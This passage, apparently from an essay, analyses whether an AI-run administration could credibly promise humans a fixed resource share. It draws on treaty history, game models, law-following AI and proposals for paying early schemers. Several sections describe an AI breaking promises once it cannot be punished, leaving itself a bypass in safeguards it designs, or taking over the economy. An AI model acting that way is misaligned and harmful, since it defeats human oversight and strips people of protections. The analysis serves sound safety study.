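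### Why the powerful obey written limits

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson addresses the general problem of why people strong enough to ignore a constitution, which is only a document, would obey its limits. One answer is that others would resist if they didn't. Barry Weingast, whose work with North on English debt appeared earlier, developed this idea in a 1997 model in which a ruler can rob one group of citizens and stay in power as long as the other group doesn't resist.

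Suppose the administration falls if both humans and the AIs that work for it resist, but survives if only one group does. Each group loses 1 unit by resisting. If the administration takes 8 units from humans, the AIs stay quiet because they lose nothing by doing so. Humans can foresee this, so they don't resist either. Now suppose the AIs think that if the administration gets away with taking from humans, it may take from them next. If staying quiet raises their own chance of losing 8 units by more than one in eight, they do better to resist, provided they expect humans to resist too.

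A written limit helps in this model because it defines what counts as a violation for both groups, so each can expect the other to react to the same event. "The share must not fall below 20 percent" does this better than "humans must receive fair treatment." But the limit works only if the second group has a reason to care. English-speaking South Africans had one in 1951, because the same rule protected their language. American settlers had no such reason in 1900, since they had no treaty land to lose and some hoped to receive the tribes' land.

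This makes it important to the 20 percent promise whether other powerful AIs would see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. It also explains why adding keyholders is a poor substitute for enforcement, since their power to refuse to sign does not constrain an administration that no longer asks for signatures.

### Would a superintelligence have any reason to pay?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that humans should not expect a superintelligence to keep a promise to them. In their example, a young AI that humans could still shut down offers them a share of the universe's resources if they let it grow. Yudkowsky and Soares say humans should refuse, because the mature AI would probably not value promises for their own sake and would have no practical reason to keep this one.

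The practical argument is that once nobody can punish the AI, keeping its promise uses resources and gains it nothing. On this account, the AI is like a player in the last round of a repeated game, who can cheat without fear of retaliation. The account's historical example is European powers, which broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Those powers already had imperfect reputations, so breaking one more promise did them little harm.

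Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, and that a young AI might be sincere. But they doubt its promise would bind the more capable system it becomes, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. They also warn against letting the AI help design the safeguards, since an AI clever enough to build strong ones could also leave itself a way around them. If the administration drafted the 20 percent charter, it might have planned a bypass from the start.

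History is less one-sided than the comparison suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that some European groups mostly kept their treaties and that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously. They base their conclusion mainly on the view that AIs would lack the motives that sometimes restrained humans.

### Replies about values, property and law

The most direct reply is that AIs may value keeping promises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people keep some promises that don't benefit them because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than honesty limited to cases where others might find out. Training might also produce a habit broader than its rewards required. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would lead to the same shortcut, and they expect any preference about promises to take a strange form in a superintelligence. But developers can train for promise-keeping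 directly, using a great deal of human writing about it. No experiment has shown whether such a preference would survive in a system far more capable than its makers.

A weak preference for keeping promises may be enough if the payment is a small part of the flow. If the flow grows from 100 units to 10,000, a fixed payment of 20 units falls from 20 percent of the flow to 0.2 percent, and even a slightly honest administration might keep paying. A promised 20 percent share stays at 20 percent however much the flow grows, so humans who insist on a share of future growth need an administration that cares more about keeping its word. They could also ask for a small fixed minimum, which an administration might still pay even if it abandoned the full share.

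Another reply is that AIs will need stable rules among themselves. AIs that trade and own property need courts and records they can trust, and taking the human share might damage both. In 2024 the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed giving AIs legal personhood and the right to sue. An AI that relied on courts to protect its contracts could lose that protection if the administration corrupted the courts.

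This reply works only if AIs cannot easily separate their own rights from humans' rights. *Lone Wolf* is a bad precedent for it because the decision let Congress override the tribes' treaty without making settlers' titles to the same land less secure. Those titles stayed secure because everyone could see where the exception ended. AIs could likewise adopt the rule that contracts bind except when they benefit humans. Such a rule would be hard to maintain if humans and AIs jointly owned companies, or if AIs often bought and sold claims that had once belonged to humans.

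Developers might also build AIs to obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, calls this law-following AI and argues that it would make agreements about the future more credible. He imagines two AI companies that agree to share their profits. One fears that the other's AI will secretly earn money and send it directly to shareholders, or corrupt the courts so that nobody can collect. O'Keefe would have both companies use only law-following AIs, let a neutral inspector examine them, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of stricter limits on the AIs. He accepts that these measures would not make the agreement completely secure.

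A government or company can act only through its agents, so agents that refuse unlawful orders would make it much harder to breach a promise or use force. If the AIs that run the power lines refused to deliver only 12 percent when the charter required 20, the administration would have nobody to carry out its order. O'Keefe's rule about ambiguity would also discourage self-serving readings of "resource flow."

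But the highest courts approved both historical bypasses, so law-following officials would have removed Coloured voters from the roll in 1956 and opened the reservation in 1901. The charter's drafting therefore matters more, since a gap like the unprotected size of the Senate would let an obedient AI cut the share without breaking any law. Humans would also need to know that nobody had retrained the AIs to read the law differently.

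### Several performers

None of these replies guarantees that the administration will go on paying. Another remedy is to have several independent performers who can each deliver what the promise requires, so that a few refusals don't matter. Humans want it to be hard to assemble enough consents from keyholders but easy to assemble enough deliveries from performers.

Suppose each performer stops delivering in a given year with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and humans need 20 units.

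| Performers | Each can deliver | Total capacity | Chance that humans get less than 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 units | 20 units | 10% |
| 3 | 20 units | 60 units | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10 units | 30 units | 2.8% |
| 5 | 5 units | 25 units | 8.1% |

Three full-sized performers are by far the safest, but they require three times the capacity. Three that can each deliver half the share reduce the risk by almost three-quarters and require only 10 units of spare capacity. Performers can sell the output of any spare capacity until humans need it.

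Several performers, like several keyholders, add much less protection if a single event, such as the failure of a shared power line or an order from the administration, can stop them all. They should therefore have separate plants, lines and owners.

They also need a reason to step in. If each must cover the full 20 units when the others stop, each may wait for another to do it. Suppose each would lose 10 units from damage to its reputation if humans went unpaid. None would spend 20 units alone to prevent that, although all three would gain by splitting the cost at about 6.7 units each. The charter could solve this by setting each performer's normal contribution and the order in which the others cover a shortfall, and by repaying them from a deposit the defaulter made in advance.

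Redundant performers help most when one of them stops delivering. They help less if the administration lawfully reinterprets the terms, because all performers who follow the official reading will reduce their deliveries at the same time. Humans could reduce this risk by having each performer continue at the old rate until the assembly confirms the new one. Force is harder to guard against, but an administration that must seize three sets of plants will have more trouble acting quickly or in secret.

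The most reliable performer might be one that humans run themselves. If people owned and operated plants that produced 20 units, they would need only a promise not to interfere, not a promise of delivery. Ownership would not fully protect them. Congress took land where the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache already lived, even though the treaty had guaranteed them its "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation," according to *Lone Wolf v Hitchcock*, a guide for history teachers. But the administration would have to take something away rather than just stop deliveries, and others would be more likely to notice. Human-run plants would also have to grow with the economy, or 20 units would soon be much less than 20 percent.

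### Spreading a promise across named people

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) tries to solve the reverse problem, in which AIs have to trust people. In its scheme, a company wants to pay its AIs for being safe and useful. AIs cannot sue, so the company signs separate contracts with many named people. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that the AIs cooperate, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AIs have complied and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the AIs to spend the payment as they ask.

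If the company doesn't pay, any of these people can sue it. Their own promises to the AIs are not legally enforceable, so the AIs would suggest people they trusted, preferably in several countries. The proposal lists 16 candidates, mostly American, including AI researchers and philosophers.

Spreading the payment is different from having redundant performers. Suppose the company divides it equally among 16 people who would each keep their word with probability 0.9. The AIs receive 90 percent of the money on average, the same as if one such person held it all. They are more likely to receive something, because 16 independent people are very unlikely to all break their promises. To make full payment more likely too, the company would have to put up more money than it owed, as with the 60 units of capacity for a 20-unit share.

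A failure of the company or the courts can still defeat all the contracts at once. If the company goes bankrupt, none of the 16 receives anything, and the proposal notes that the contracts would be worthless if a seizure of power destroyed the legal system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* instead suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold donations for a particular AI. The AI would then have to trust mainly the foundation rather than the company. Redwood warns that the law may not bind such trustees well, so the company should also choose people who care about the task.

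Commenters on the 2025 proposal pointed out that a company controls most of what its AIs see, so it could show them a forged contract or a forged message from someone they trust. The proposal's author agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution. Both designs share it, because humans who learn about the flow only from the administration's meters could be deceived in a similar way.

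Another commenter objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. The author replied that the scheme is for AIs that cannot yet take over. But in the 20 percent example, the humans are the weaker party, relying on a promiser that has already taken over most of the economy. They could still copy part of the scheme by dividing the payments among several AIs with good records of keeping their word. The author now thinks most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from the legal mechanism. Humans would find this habit harder to judge in an AI, whose developer could change it through retraining.
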